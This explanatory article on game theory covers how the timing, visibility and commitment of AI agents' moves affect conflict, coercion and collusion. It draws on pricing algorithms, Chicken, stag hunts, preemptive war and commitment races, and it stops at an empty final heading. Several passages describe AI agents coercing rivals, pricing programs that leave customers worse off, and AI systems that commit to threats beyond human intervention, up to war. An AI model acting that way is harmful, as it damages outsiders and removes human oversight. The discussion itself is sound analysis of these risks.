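# How the timing and order of AI agents' moves affect the risk of conflict

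## What move order, latency and commitment mean

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They now trade, set prices, buy supplies, write software and guard networks for people and firms, and they increasingly deal with other agents. These agents seldom act at the same instant. One firm may deploy its agent a month before a competitor. One agent may react in milliseconds and another in minutes. Some owners can rewrite their agent's instructions at any time, while others have given up that freedom. These differences change what each agent knows when it chooses and what it can credibly threaten, so they may also change how often two agents reach an outcome that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Most of the tools for studying this come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

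Anthropic set several copies of its model Claude to work in parallel on one body of code. Each of these agents had its own local version of the files. To avoid doing the same job twice, an agent claimed a task by writing a short text file, called a "lock", into a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the second to pick another. According to course slides from UT Austin, the agent writes the lock, records it in its local copy, fetches everyone else's changes and then uploads its own. Suppose agent A writes its lock at noon and uploads it four seconds later, while agent B writes its lock one second after noon and uploads it two seconds after that. B gets the task because its claim reached the others first, even though A wrote its lock earlier.

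The four seconds during which nobody else could see A's claim are a *visibility lag*. *Latency* is the time between an event and an agent's completed response to it. The agents' interaction is *asynchronous* because each acts on its own clock, without waiting for a shared round.

Little is at stake between A and B, since they work for the same employer and the loser moves on. The incentives change when agents have different owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user gains by claiming tables before he knows which one he wants, but nobody else can book one in the meantime.

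### Order as information

In game theory, whether two moves are simultaneous or sequential depends on what the second mover knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, they are playing a simultaneous-move game. Moves are sequential when one party chooses after seeing the other's choice, as in chess.

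Game theorists draw a game as a tree of decision points and group the points that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*. To show simultaneous moves, they let the players move in any fixed order and put the points that differ only in unseen earlier choices into a single information set (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The order in the tree is then arbitrary. Market designers can produce the same effect by *batching*, which means collecting the moves that arrive within an interval and processing them together, so that arriving early within the interval brings no advantage.

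The *leader* commits first, and the *follower* observes that commitment and responds to it. Garrido-Merchán writes that "a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader".

A party's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every party is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. With Garrido-Merchán's numbers, they then earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Other games have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the order of moves can determine which one the players reach.

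Real agents often see each other's moves late or imperfectly, and theorists have disagreed about how much this matters. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader loses the advantage of moving first if the follower sees its move with even slight noise. In equilibrium, the follower already expects a particular move, so it attributes any different signal to noise and ignores it. Since the leader cannot influence the follower, both play as they would if they moved simultaneously. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if the players never randomise. If they can randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred result when the noise is small.

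The experimental evidence favours the reply. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tests four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and finds no support for his prediction among experienced players. An imperfect view of the leader's move therefore does not by itself remove the leader's advantage, although we cannot tell from theory alone which equilibrium a given pair of agents will settle on.

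People also sometimes respond to the order of moves when they have no information about the earlier move itself. Weber, Camerer and Knez's *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games* starts from earlier experiments in which people behaved differently when they knew someone else had moved first, even though they couldn't see the move. According to standard theory, this knowledge should have made no difference. The effect is disputed, and it would be rash to assume either that AI agents share it or that they don't.

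### Three clocks

Which program moved first can depend on whether we compare deployment order, turns or latency. Suppose a shop sets its prices by software. The owner chooses a rule, such as "two per cent below the cheapest rival, but never below cost", and leaves it running. *Deployment order* is the order in which competitors put their agents or rules into operation. The program's *turns* are the moments when it posts prices, and its *latency* is the time it needs to respond when a rival changes a price. A program that can compute a new price in a millisecond but may post only on Sundays cannot answer a rival's Monday price cut until the following Sunday.

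Each clock has a counterpart in actual markets or in models of them:

- **Deployment.** *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models two sellers who each choose a rule that turns the rival's price into their own. Chances to revise the rule come at random, separately for each seller and less often than prices change. In between, the two rules react to each other mechanically, so each seller is bound for a while by what it chose.
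- **Turns.** Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers changed prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so once a week, early on Sunday morning.
- **Latency.** Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, mention a software vendor whose basic version updates prices hourly and whose premium version reacts to competitors in 90 seconds.

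An agent can move first on one timescale and second on another. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a firm with a pricing program faces a slower rival. Each period runs from one of the rival's price changes to the next, and both firms post a price when it begins. After a lag, the program reads the rival's price and adjusts its own. The adjusted price holds for the rest of the period, and α is the share of the period that remains. If α is three quarters and the rival reprices weekly, the program adjusts its price after 42 hours and the new price holds for more than five days. A second parameter sets the probability that the firm can rewrite its pricing rule in each period.

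The firm with the program is the textbook leader if its rule is permanent and it has no speed advantage, and the textbook follower if it reacts instantly but makes no commitment from one period to the next. Repricing software in use tends to combine commitment with speed, since firms seldom revise their rules while the program changes prices quickly. Such a firm sets its rule before the rival chooses a price, and sets its own price afterwards. In the model, this combination gives the firm more power than either feature alone, because the rival knows that the program will undercut any price cut before the rival can move again.

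Being slow can also be an advantage. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) describes markets in which a firm does better with a deliberately slow algorithm. Because the firm is slow to lower its high price, its rival also lowers its price more slowly, and prices stay high for longer. The paper predicts this where customers are loyal, where capacity is limited or where competition has sharp tipping points. In zero-sum settings, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, it finds that every player instead wants to be faster, which leads to an arms race.

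### Commitment, and why anyone would believe a program

A *commitment* binds its maker to a course of action, so that they either cannot back out or would lose something by doing so. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when the other parties believe its maker will follow through. People commit themselves by signing contracts, paying deposits or staking their reputations.

Software gives agents other ways to commit. An AI system can commit to erasing what it has learned in confidence, whereas a person cannot forget at will. Another agent could in principle read its code, or run a copy on test cases, before dealing with it. Garrido-Merchán describes frozen weights, which are model parameters that nobody will retrain, as machine learning's equivalent of a credible commitment. Spending money can also make a commitment credible. Economists long dismissed leader-and-follower models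 of pricing because they saw no reason for a firm to keep a commitment against its short-run interest while its rival reacted. Brown and MacKay argue that investment in automation gives the firm a reason, since a firm that has built its pricing around a system cannot easily act as though it had not.

Other features of software make commitments by AI agents harder to believe. An owner can create, copy, alter or delete an agent cheaply and remotely, and can show a counterpart one program while running another. Hammond and colleagues note that mutual inspection of code has no practical applications yet, and that monitoring which agent an owner is running raises privacy problems. Frozen weights bind an owner only if something prevents the owner from loading new ones. In practice, the other side has to trust the arrangements around the program at least as much as the program itself.

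Removing anyone who could call off a commitment is the surest way to make it believable, and also the most dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate the trade-off: the system deterred because it was largely irrevocable, but this also meant there would have been little chance to stop a launch triggered by mistake.

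### Conflict, coercion and collusion

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among parties whose interests partly agree and partly clash. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, so parties in conflict have wasted something they could have shared. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a fishery by its users.

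They count coercion as one form of conflict. When studying timing, it is better to separate the two, because a threat that succeeds need never be carried out. In *coercion*, one party gives way to another's credible threat. Little or nothing is destroyed, but the gains move to whoever made the threat. Counting only open fights would make a shift from fighting to coercion look like progress. In *collusion*, parties who should be competing stop doing so, which harms customers or other outsiders.

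Two shops selling the same goods can end up in any of these positions. In a price war both lose money, so the shops are in conflict, though their customers benefit from the low prices. If both shops come to hold prices high together, the war ends but customers pay more. In the model of Brown and MacKay, the faster shop doesn't need its rival to collude. It follows a rule of immediately undercutting any low price, so a rival that considers only its current profit chooses to raise its price. The faster shop can then earn more, and customers can end up worse off, than if the two shops had fully colluded.

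Cutting one side's latency could thus reduce price wars but increase coercion and leave people who had no say worse off. Anyone who calls an order of moves "safer" therefore needs to specify who it is safer for.

### Timing among the risks of multi-agent systems

The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues divides the failures of groups of AI agents into conflict, collusion and miscoordination. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as Claude's copies would without their locks. Seven risk factors can cause these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only at the level of the group) and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

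Move order bears on several factors on this list but is not listed separately. It is most closely linked to commitment and destabilising dynamics, but it also relates to information asymmetry, since a visibility lag is itself an information asymmetry.

Commitment can both prevent and cause conflict. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing power helped cause the First World War, and that Russia might have averted the war if it had been able to bind itself not to expand. Without such a promise, a state may turn to *preemption*, acting early because it expects the other side to gain by acting first. But a party that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. If two parties can both do so, they may enter a *commitment race*, in which each hurries to bind itself before it sees what the other has done.

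Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adjusting to one another. The best-known case is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues say that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the fall but did not cause it. They worry more broadly that competition pushes firms to use agents that act far faster than the people overseeing them.

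Even slow, simple machines can create a feedback loop. Brown and MacKay recount how one bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Neither rule looks alarming alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round, and the book reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, this would take a little over fifty rounds. The owners would have about two days to notice if there were one round an hour, and a year if there were one a week.

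## How the order of moves changes simple games

Four classic games, with two players and two choices each, are small enough to solve by hand, whether the players move simultaneously or in sequence. The sequential versions assume that the player who moves first, the leader, cannot take its move back and that the follower sees it before choosing. Game theorists solve these versions by *backward induction*: they work out the follower's best response to each possible first move, then find the first move that gives the leader the highest payoff given those responses. A pair such as (2,0) gives the two players' payoffs, with the leader's first when there is one.

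### Chicken

In Chicken, two parties want the same thing, and each can claim it or yield. Two purchasing agents that both want the last delivery slot of the day are in roughly this position. If one claims it and the other yields, the claimant gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. If both claim it, they collide and each loses 10.

With simultaneous moves, the game has two equilibria in which one party claims and the other yields, but it does not determine which party does which. In a third equilibrium, each party claims with the same probability *p*. A party will randomise only if both choices have the same expected payoff. The expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p* for claiming and 1 − *p* for yielding, and these are equal when *p* is 1/11. The parties therefore collide in one of every 121 plays on average, and each has an expected payoff of 10/11, or about 0.91.

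If one party instead moves first and the other sees its move, the follower gets 0 by yielding to a claim and −10 by claiming too, so it yields. The leader foresees this and claims. The result is always (2,0), which avoids collisions and raises the combined payoff from 1.82 to 2. The leader gains more than this increase, however, because the follower's payoff falls from 0.91 to 0. Moving in sequence therefore replaces conflict with coercion, and the follower would prefer simultaneous moves despite the occasional collision.

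Collisions disappear only if the leader can predict the follower. Suppose one follower in ten claims regardless of the leader's move, perhaps because its owner has locked it into claiming, and the leader knows this proportion but can't tell which kind of follower it faces. Claiming gives the leader 2 nine times in ten and −10 once in ten, an average of 0.8. Yielding gives it 0, because either kind of follower then takes the prize. The leader therefore claims, so one play in ten ends in a collision.

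With simultaneous moves, the same party would yield, because yielding is better against an opponent who claims more than one time in eleven. Ordinary opponents would expect this and claim, and nobody would collide. So a visible first move causes collisions here, although it prevents them when each side knows the other's payoffs. This happens whenever the share of stubborn followers is between one in eleven and one in six.

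### The stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag, worth 4 to each, only if they work together. Either can catch a hare alone and get 3, whatever the other does. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

If the hunters choose simultaneously, both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The second is worse for both, but neither hunter can do better by switching alone. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter joins with a probability above three quarters. Hare is therefore *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Garrido-Merchán notes that programs which learn independently, with some noise, settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another would give them all higher payoffs.

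In the Stag Hunt, a visible first move removes the bad equilibrium, in which both players hunt hare. A follower that sees the leader hunting the stag gets 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hare, so it joins. The leader expects this and hunts the stag. Both get 4, and unlike in Chicken, neither player is made worse off by the change.

The leader still runs a risk, since it gets 0 if the follower misses its move or responds foolishly. It should hunt only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of a sensible response. But it no longer has to guess what the other agent expects it to do, as it did when both moved simultaneously.

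### The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the order of moves doesn't change the outcome. The second player earns more by defecting whatever the first player did, so the first player gains nothing by cooperating, and both defect.

Committing to a rule instead of a move can help. Suppose one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other has already cooperated. With the payoffs given earlier, the other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The player with the rule commits first but acts last, like the fast pricing program described earlier. The rule has to be binding, because the player who made it would gain by defecting once the other has cooperated.

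In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and the winner takes 1 from the loser. If they move at the same time, each shows heads half the time and averages 0. If one player must show its coin first, the other wins every time. Both therefore prefer to wait, and without a deadline neither may ever move.

Moving first is an advantage in Chicken, but moving second is better in matching pennies. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies games in which each player chooses one of two dates to move. A player can move early to make the opponent respond, or wait and choose the best response to the opponent's move. Van Damme and Hurkens find that most equilibria in which players randomise do not survive when players can choose their dates. The equilibrium of Chicken in which both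 players randomise and neither is favoured therefore looks fragile once agents control their own timing, and competition to move first becomes a source of risk itself.

### What leadership is worth, and to whom

A leader in matching pennies always loses, which seems to conflict with a general theorem that leading does no harm in two-player games. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it could get in the simultaneous game. Either version may have several equilibria, so they compare whole sets of payoffs. They do this for both Nash equilibria and *correlated* equilibria, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light tells each player what to do and neither gains by disobeying.

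The theorem is consistent with the result for matching pennies because the theorem lets the leader commit to probabilities. The leader can bind itself to toss a fair coin, and the follower learns of this commitment but not how the coin lands. The follower has nothing to exploit, so the leader averages 0, as it would with simultaneous moves. Security planners use the same idea when they randomise patrols. An attacker may know how often guards visit each site without knowing where they are tonight. An agent does not have this protection if its opponent learns its actual move before acting.

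The leader also needs enough freedom to choose what it commits to. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders that can only commit to staying within a set of actions, such as a range of outputs. If the available sets are successive intervals, the leader's payoff stays between what it gets from full commitment and what it gets from simultaneous moves. With other collections of sets, the leader can get less than its worst payoff from simultaneous moves. An instruction that only partly binds an agent may therefore be worse for the agent's owner than no instruction.

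In practice, leaders often don't know what the follower wants, and the follower may have reason to mislead them. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether a leader can learn a follower's hidden payoffs through repeated interaction when the follower knows what the leader is trying to do. In the best-known case, a seller facing one patient buyer, the leader cannot profit from learning because the buyer holds back purchases to keep later prices low. But for games with randomly drawn payoffs, they proved that the probability that learning is useful approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. They assumed the leader can fully commit to a policy for all rounds. Without that commitment, followers have more reason to hide what they want, since the leader can use anything it learns against them.

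Von Stengel and Zamir's result does not protect the follower. In Chicken, a leader that committed to claiming slightly more than one time in eleven would make the follower yield every time. The two would never collide, and the follower would average about 0.91, the same as with simultaneous moves. But the leader would average only about 1.09, so it prefers to always claim and get 2.

Leadership can even make an outcome wasteful that was not so before. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through an example from Bagwell. One can read it as two firms deciding how much to produce, where the leader may expand or hold and the follower may retreat or hold:

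| | Follower retreats | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose simultaneously, the leader holds, because holding earns it one more than expanding whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is also to hold, and each earns 4. If the leader can visibly commit to expanding, the follower retreats, and the leader earns 5 and the follower 2. Both would do better if the leader held while the follower retreated, which would earn them 6 and 3, but the follower retreats only because it sees the leader expanding. Under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition of conflict, the players have moved from an efficient outcome to a conflict, although neither carried out a threat or made a mistake.

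### When the follower sees badly or has to pay to look

The same example illustrates the dispute between Bagwell and his critics. Suppose the follower reads the leader's move correctly 99 times in 100. If the follower were certain that the leader would expand, it would retreat whatever its reading showed. The leader could then earn 6 instead of 5 by holding, so certain expansion cannot be an equilibrium. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is that of the simultaneous game, in which both hold.

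Van Damme and Hurkens's reply depends on the leader being slightly unpredictable. If the leader expands 99 per cent of the time and holds 1 per cent, a reading of "hold" is equally likely to be a real hold or a misread expansion, so the follower has a reason to act on its readings. It always retreats when it reads "expand" and retreats about 49 per cent of the time when it reads "hold". These responses make the two choices equally good for the leader, which averages 4.99, almost the full value of leading. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the readings are at least 75 per cent accurate. At that limit, the leader still averages 4.5.

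There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader expands only 1 per cent of the time. People seem to reach the equilibrium the leader prefers. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, 19 of 20 leaders made the leadership move by the fifth round when the noise was 1 per cent. With more players, the result is weaker. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that in nearly all games, at least one of the outcomes reached with perfect observation can still be approximately reached when the noise is small, but not necessarily all of them.

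Noise causes a different problem in Chicken and the stag hunt. Bagwell showed that the noisy game has the same equilibria without randomising as the simultaneous game. In both games, these include the leader's preferred outcome, but also outcomes that a clear view of the leader's move had excluded. In the stag hunt, a follower that expects the leader to go for hare will dismiss any sign of stag hunting as an error, so the leader does best to go for hare. In Chicken, a follower that ignores its readings and always claims can force the leader to yield. If the leader instead expects the follower to yield and claims, they collide, even though each is playing its part in one of the equilibria.

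Commitment can lose more of its value when observing the leader's move takes a little effort than when the observation is noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if observing the move lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. A follower that is sure what the leader will do gains nothing by checking, and a leader that nobody checks has no reason to keep a commitment that lowers its own payoff. Checking another agent's code or running it on test cases also takes effort, so a commitment that others could verify may influence nobody. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes, more often when the mistakes lower their payoffs only a little.

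### When agents can keep changing their moves

In the games so far, the first move is final. But many agents interact repeatedly and can change their earlier moves, each on its own schedule. If they all make changes at the same time, they can remain in a bad equilibrium indefinitely, because each expects the others not to switch and none can show in advance that it intends to.

Taking turns can break this deadlock. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, studied *pure coordination* games, in which all players' payoffs are identical up to a change of scale. For example, two software agents might be choosing between file formats for the same employer. One agent can change its choice only in odd periods and the other only in even periods, so each choice stands for two periods. If the players are patient enough, every equilibrium leads to the best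 outcome.

The proof begins with two agents that already share the best format. Staying with it gives an agent the maximum payoff for that period, so in equilibrium an agent would leave only to avoid a larger loss later. Only the other agent could cause that loss, by abandoning the best format in its turn. But the other agent has the same payoffs and would lose just as much, so it would do this only to avoid a still larger loss. The loss being avoided would have to grow by at least a fixed amount at each step, which is impossible because payoffs have a lower limit, so neither agent ever leaves.

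An agent using the worse format will switch to the better one first only if it cares enough about the future to accept one period of mismatch. It knows that the other agent will switch at its next turn and that both will then stay. Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to turns that come at random times, as long as no two players revise their choices at the same instant.

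This result requires the players to have identical payoffs. If their interests differ even slightly, very patient players can again sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, including wasteful ones. Agents with different owners will nearly always have somewhat different interests. The result does not cover the stag hunt either, because a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 3.

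Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, worked out what happens in such cases. In their model, the game runs continuously and each player's chances to revise arrive at random at a rate λ, while the players discount the future at a rate *r*. The ratio *k* = λ/(λ + *r*) is close to 1 when players are patient or revise often. They look at equilibria in which each player responds only to the other's current choice. In the stag hunt, two conditions must hold for all such equilibria to end with both hunting the stag:

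- A player at the hare equilibrium must be willing to hunt alone until the other joins. It gets 0 while it waits and 4 afterwards, against a steady 3, so *k* must be above 3/4.
- A player at the stag equilibrium must be willing to stay even if it expects the other to leave at the first chance. This requires *k* to be below 1/3.

In this stag hunt, no level of patience makes players willing both to lead the way out of the bad equilibrium and to stay in the good one. When players can revise their moves more often, a player loses less by leading the other out of the bad equilibrium, but is also more tempted to abandon the good one before the other does. Taking turns therefore doesn't guarantee success, although a single irreversible first move does.

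If the hare is worth less than 2, sufficiently patient players always end up hunting the stag. If it is worth between 2 and about 2.47, players are certain to do so only at intermediate levels of patience. Above 2.47, there is no guarantee that they will.

A shared deadline helps players settle on one outcome. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) studied players who can revise their planned actions at random, separate moments until a fixed deadline. If one outcome is best for everybody, as in the stag hunt, it is the only equilibrium outcome. If each player prefers a different equilibrium, as in Chicken, only one of them remains in almost every case. Which one remains depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise relative to the other. A difference in revision speed can therefore decide who gives way, even when both players face the same deadline.

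Even among such simple games, then, moving from simultaneous to sequential play has no uniform effect:

| Game | Simultaneous moves | Sequential moves | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, payoffs known | Collision in 1 of 121 plays; about 0.91 each | No collisions; 2 and 0 | Safer, but the follower pays |
| Chicken, one follower in ten always claims | No collisions | Collision in 1 of 10 plays | Less stable |
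| Stag hunt, final first move | Both stag and both hare are equilibria | Both hunt the stag | Safer for both |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Both defect | Both defect | Unchanged |
| Matching pennies | Each averages 0 | The follower always wins | Less stable, since each wants to wait |
| Bagwell's example | 4 and 4 | 5 and 2, though both would prefer 6 and 3 | More wasteful |
| Repeated pure coordination | Players can stay stuck in a bad equilibrium | Patient players reach the best outcome | Safer for both |
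| Repeated stag hunt, reversible moves | Players can stay stuck on hare | Players can stay stuck on hare, unless there is a deadline | Unchanged without a deadline, safer with one |

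## Races to strike or commit first

In the games so far, the players didn't choose who moved first. But if the leader does better than the follower, both will try to lead, and the race can do more harm than the original dispute. Political scientists have long studied this problem in war, where striking first may improve a side's chances of winning.

### When no peaceful division holds

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares two hostile states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise to keep one. In many games, players cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, but that does not help here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

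Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a peaceful division would give *x* to A and 1 − *x* to B. A wins a war with probability *f* if it strikes first, and with a lower probability *s* if B does. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins.

- A expects *f* − *a* from striking first, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that much.
- B expects 1 − *s* − *b* from striking first, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at most *s* + *b*.

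A division can satisfy both only if *f* − *a* is no more than *s* + *b*. Rearranged, the condition for peace is

*f* − *s* ≤ *a* + *b*.

The advantage of striking first must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

If A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, A might have a 0.6 chance of winning a fight when it strikes first and a 0.4 chance when B does, with each side losing 0.15 by fighting. The advantage of striking first is then 0.2, which is less than the combined loss of 0.3. Each side expects 0.45 from striking first, so any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 can last. If A's chances are instead 0.7 and 0.3, each side expects 0.55 from striking first. No division can last in that case, because the two sides would together need 1.10.

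Both sides would still prefer an equal split to a war they start at the same moment, in which each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.35. But a side that holds half the prize can gain 0.05 by striking first, and each side knows the other can too.

An advantage for attackers makes peace impossible in this way only if attacking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon finds that if attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of acceptable divisions narrows but the commitment problem does not arise. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive to both sides.

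Fearon also doubts that many wars have started this way. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other causes of war worse. Without that advantage, the acceptable range in the example would be 0.30 wide. At odds of 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 0.10 wide, which leaves less room for bluffing and for mistakes about what the other side will accept.

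He thinks preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its rival grows stronger, is more common. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, and both sides value a payoff one period away at nine tenths of an immediate one, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. A and B would be equally likely to win a war today, but A's chance of winning will rise to 60 per cent next period and stay there. A war settles ownership for good and reduces B's payoff by 1.

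If B fights now, it expects 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, A will demand so much that B only just prefers peace to a later war. That later war would be worth 4 − 1 = 3 to B, or 2.7 in today's terms. Even if A gives up the whole prize this period, B gets only 3.7 by waiting, which is less than 4, so it attacks. Both would do better with equal shares for ever, but A cannot commit to taking only half once it is stronger. B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, so it would attack even if it were sure that A never would.

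Powell (2006) shows that preemptive and preventive wars share a mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power makes promises hard to keep. By the same reasoning, a competitor's upcoming upgrade could give an agent a motive to act early even if neither reacts faster.

### Fear of being struck first

Each gunslinger would shoot even if he knew the other would not. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could drive two parties to attack when neither wants to. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. It seems that a small initial danger could grow as each man reasons further about what the other expects.

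*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) tests this intuition in a fuller version with numerical payoffs. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack together. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. Each side also has some known probability of attacking by mistake or irrationally.

If that probability is 20 per cent for the other side, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both sides can work this out, so both hold back, and the danger stays at the original 20 per cent from each side. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 50 per cent. Between calculating players, then, fear acts abruptly rather than multiplying gradually. It adds no danger below the threshold and makes war certain above it, even if only one side is over the threshold.

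The gradual spiral returns if the parties react nervously or rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that fears attack more will set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence. This causes more false alarms and more mistaken attacks, so the other side makes its own alarm more sensitive. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20 per cent. An automated defence that acts whenever a detector's score passes a threshold could create the same loop, even without anything resembling fear.

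Schelling concludes that a party may gain by making itself less able to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

Schelling's payoffs make this kind of case a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. Fearon is less worried about it because he thinks two states could easily solve the problem by talking. Two programs may not be able to do so if they have no way to reassure each other and only milliseconds to act.

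Both analyses also assume that the two parties are alone. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks what changes when an agent cannot know who else is nearby, as on an open network. In one example, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found a neighbour that will keep attacking it. If nobody else acts, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 of the next three periods if it strikes the neighbour, and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish the agent for striking, or might have dealt with the neighbour anyway.

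Dam proves that striking remains the better choice regardless of the agent's other beliefs only if the agent puts the chance of such outside action at 44.5 per cent or less. If two hundred periods follow the first, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, striking may still be the better choice, but whether it is depends on what the agent assumes about parties it has never observed.

### The commitment races problem

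An agent can also get ahead of a rival without attacking, by binding itself to a demand. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers "consequentialists", agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. It describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first among such agents can largely control what the others do, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

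An agent wins the race to commit first if its rival learns of its commitment before making one of its own, regardless of clock time. This is because each agent learns about the others gradually while making its own choices, and adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far.

Racing to commit first is dangerous because agents may commit before they know enough. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently, so when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

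His example uses two standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose, as an illustration, that two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time, of which A can use at most 50 and B can use all. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67, which is two thirds of each agent's maximum. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they together demand 117 hours, and each regards the other as a bully.

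*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models the resulting waste. Two players divide a surplus in every period and can make costly commitments to a share. If their commitments are incompatible, both get nothing in that period. If neither has committed, they split the surplus as they did the last time they avoided conflict. Conceding today can therefore weaken a player's position in later periods, which gives it a reason to hold out even at the risk of conflict.

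Kokotajlo gives several reasons why costly fights over threats, which are fairly rare among people, may be less rare among AI agents. A change to its code can commit a program for life, whereas people find it hard to bind themselves. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may care little about their reputation. Hammond and colleagues add that if a commitment is credible only when no human can intervene, owners have an incentive to hand the decision to an AI agent. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

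### How a visibility lag turns a race into a collision

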